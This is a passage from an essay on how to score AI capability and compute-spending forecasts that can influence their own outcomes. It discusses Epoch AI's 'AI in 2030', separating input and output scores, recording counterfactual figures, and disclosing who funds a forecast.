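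GPT-4.5 shows that an improvement can be real and still not cover the cost of the chips needed to deliver it. It does not show that additional compute had stopped improving models. CSET had earlier noticed that people who download models often choose medium-sized ones even when the same provider offers larger, more capable ones for free.

### Scoring forecasts that affect the outcome

Since a predicted date depends on both technology and spending, forecasters should say what spending they assume. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does this fairly well. It forecasts that compute can stay on its exponential trend until 2030 "as long as investment keeps growing". If it does, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing, and the clusters needed to train them would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI forecasts capabilities separately, and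 only for tasks at which models had already begun to improve. It gives no date for general intelligence, because nobody knows how much more compute that would take.

CSET estimated how often AI-written programs would work at budgets from $10 million to $1 trillion. Each estimate depends on a budget and has no date, so people can check it whenever somebody spends that amount.

Some feedback remains even when a forecast is conditional on continued investment. Epoch AI also argues that the abilities it predicts would have large economic value, which makes continued investment likely. The forecast of ability therefore supports the investment forecast it depends on, and readers it persuades to invest help meet the condition.

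Companies are also more likely to spend $200 billion on a cluster if their earlier models turned out well. The forecast therefore gets tested mainly in cases where it was likely to succeed, so a good record would overstate the effect of the money alone. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of large and small models from one family largely avoids this problem, because the developer trained the small ones too.

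Input and output forecasts need separate scores. The table shows what each combination of results implies.

| | Predicted ability arrived | Predicted ability did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted compute arrived** | Supports the claim that compute brings ability, if research or test-specific training can't explain the gain | Counts against the claim |
| **Predicted compute did not arrive** | Something else improved the models, or they needed less compute than expected | The claim remains untested |

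A single overall score would hide these differences. A forecaster with a good record on spending might seem trustworthy about AI's abilities, even though the forecasts may have helped bring that spending about. Revenue forecasts should also be scored separately. *AI in 2030* relied on laboratories' revenue continuing to triple each year, and by Todd's figures revenue has grown faster than that. This growth makes the clusters easier to pay for, but it doesn't test Epoch AI's predictions about biology or mathematics.

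Input forecasts should also specify a unit, because rising chip prices can fulfil a forecast made in dollars but not one made in chips.

Before publishing a forecast, forecasters should record two figures: what they expect if nobody reads it, and what they expect once people have reacted to it. In the opening example, these would be the 6 gigawatts companies would build without a forecast and the 10 they would build after a self-consistent one. The 4-gigawatt difference is the forecaster's estimate of the forecast's effect, which others can dispute. Nobody will observe what would have happened without the forecast, but a forecaster who has written down the first figure can't later present the whole 10 gigawatts as proof of foresight.

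Finally, readers need to know who paid for a forecast and who gains if people believe it. *AI in 2030* states on its first page that Google DeepMind commissioned it and that the views are the authors' own. Google sells AI computing and has to persuade its shareholders that more data centers are a good investment, so it benefits from a forecast that scaling can continue. This gives readers a reason to check the assumptions that favor Google, such as steady revenue growth, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

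METR disclosed more about its work at Anthropic. It said that it took no payment, that Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not publish. Companies that show compute forecasts to investors could likewise name the suppliers who own their shares and state how much of the predicted spending those suppliers would receive.
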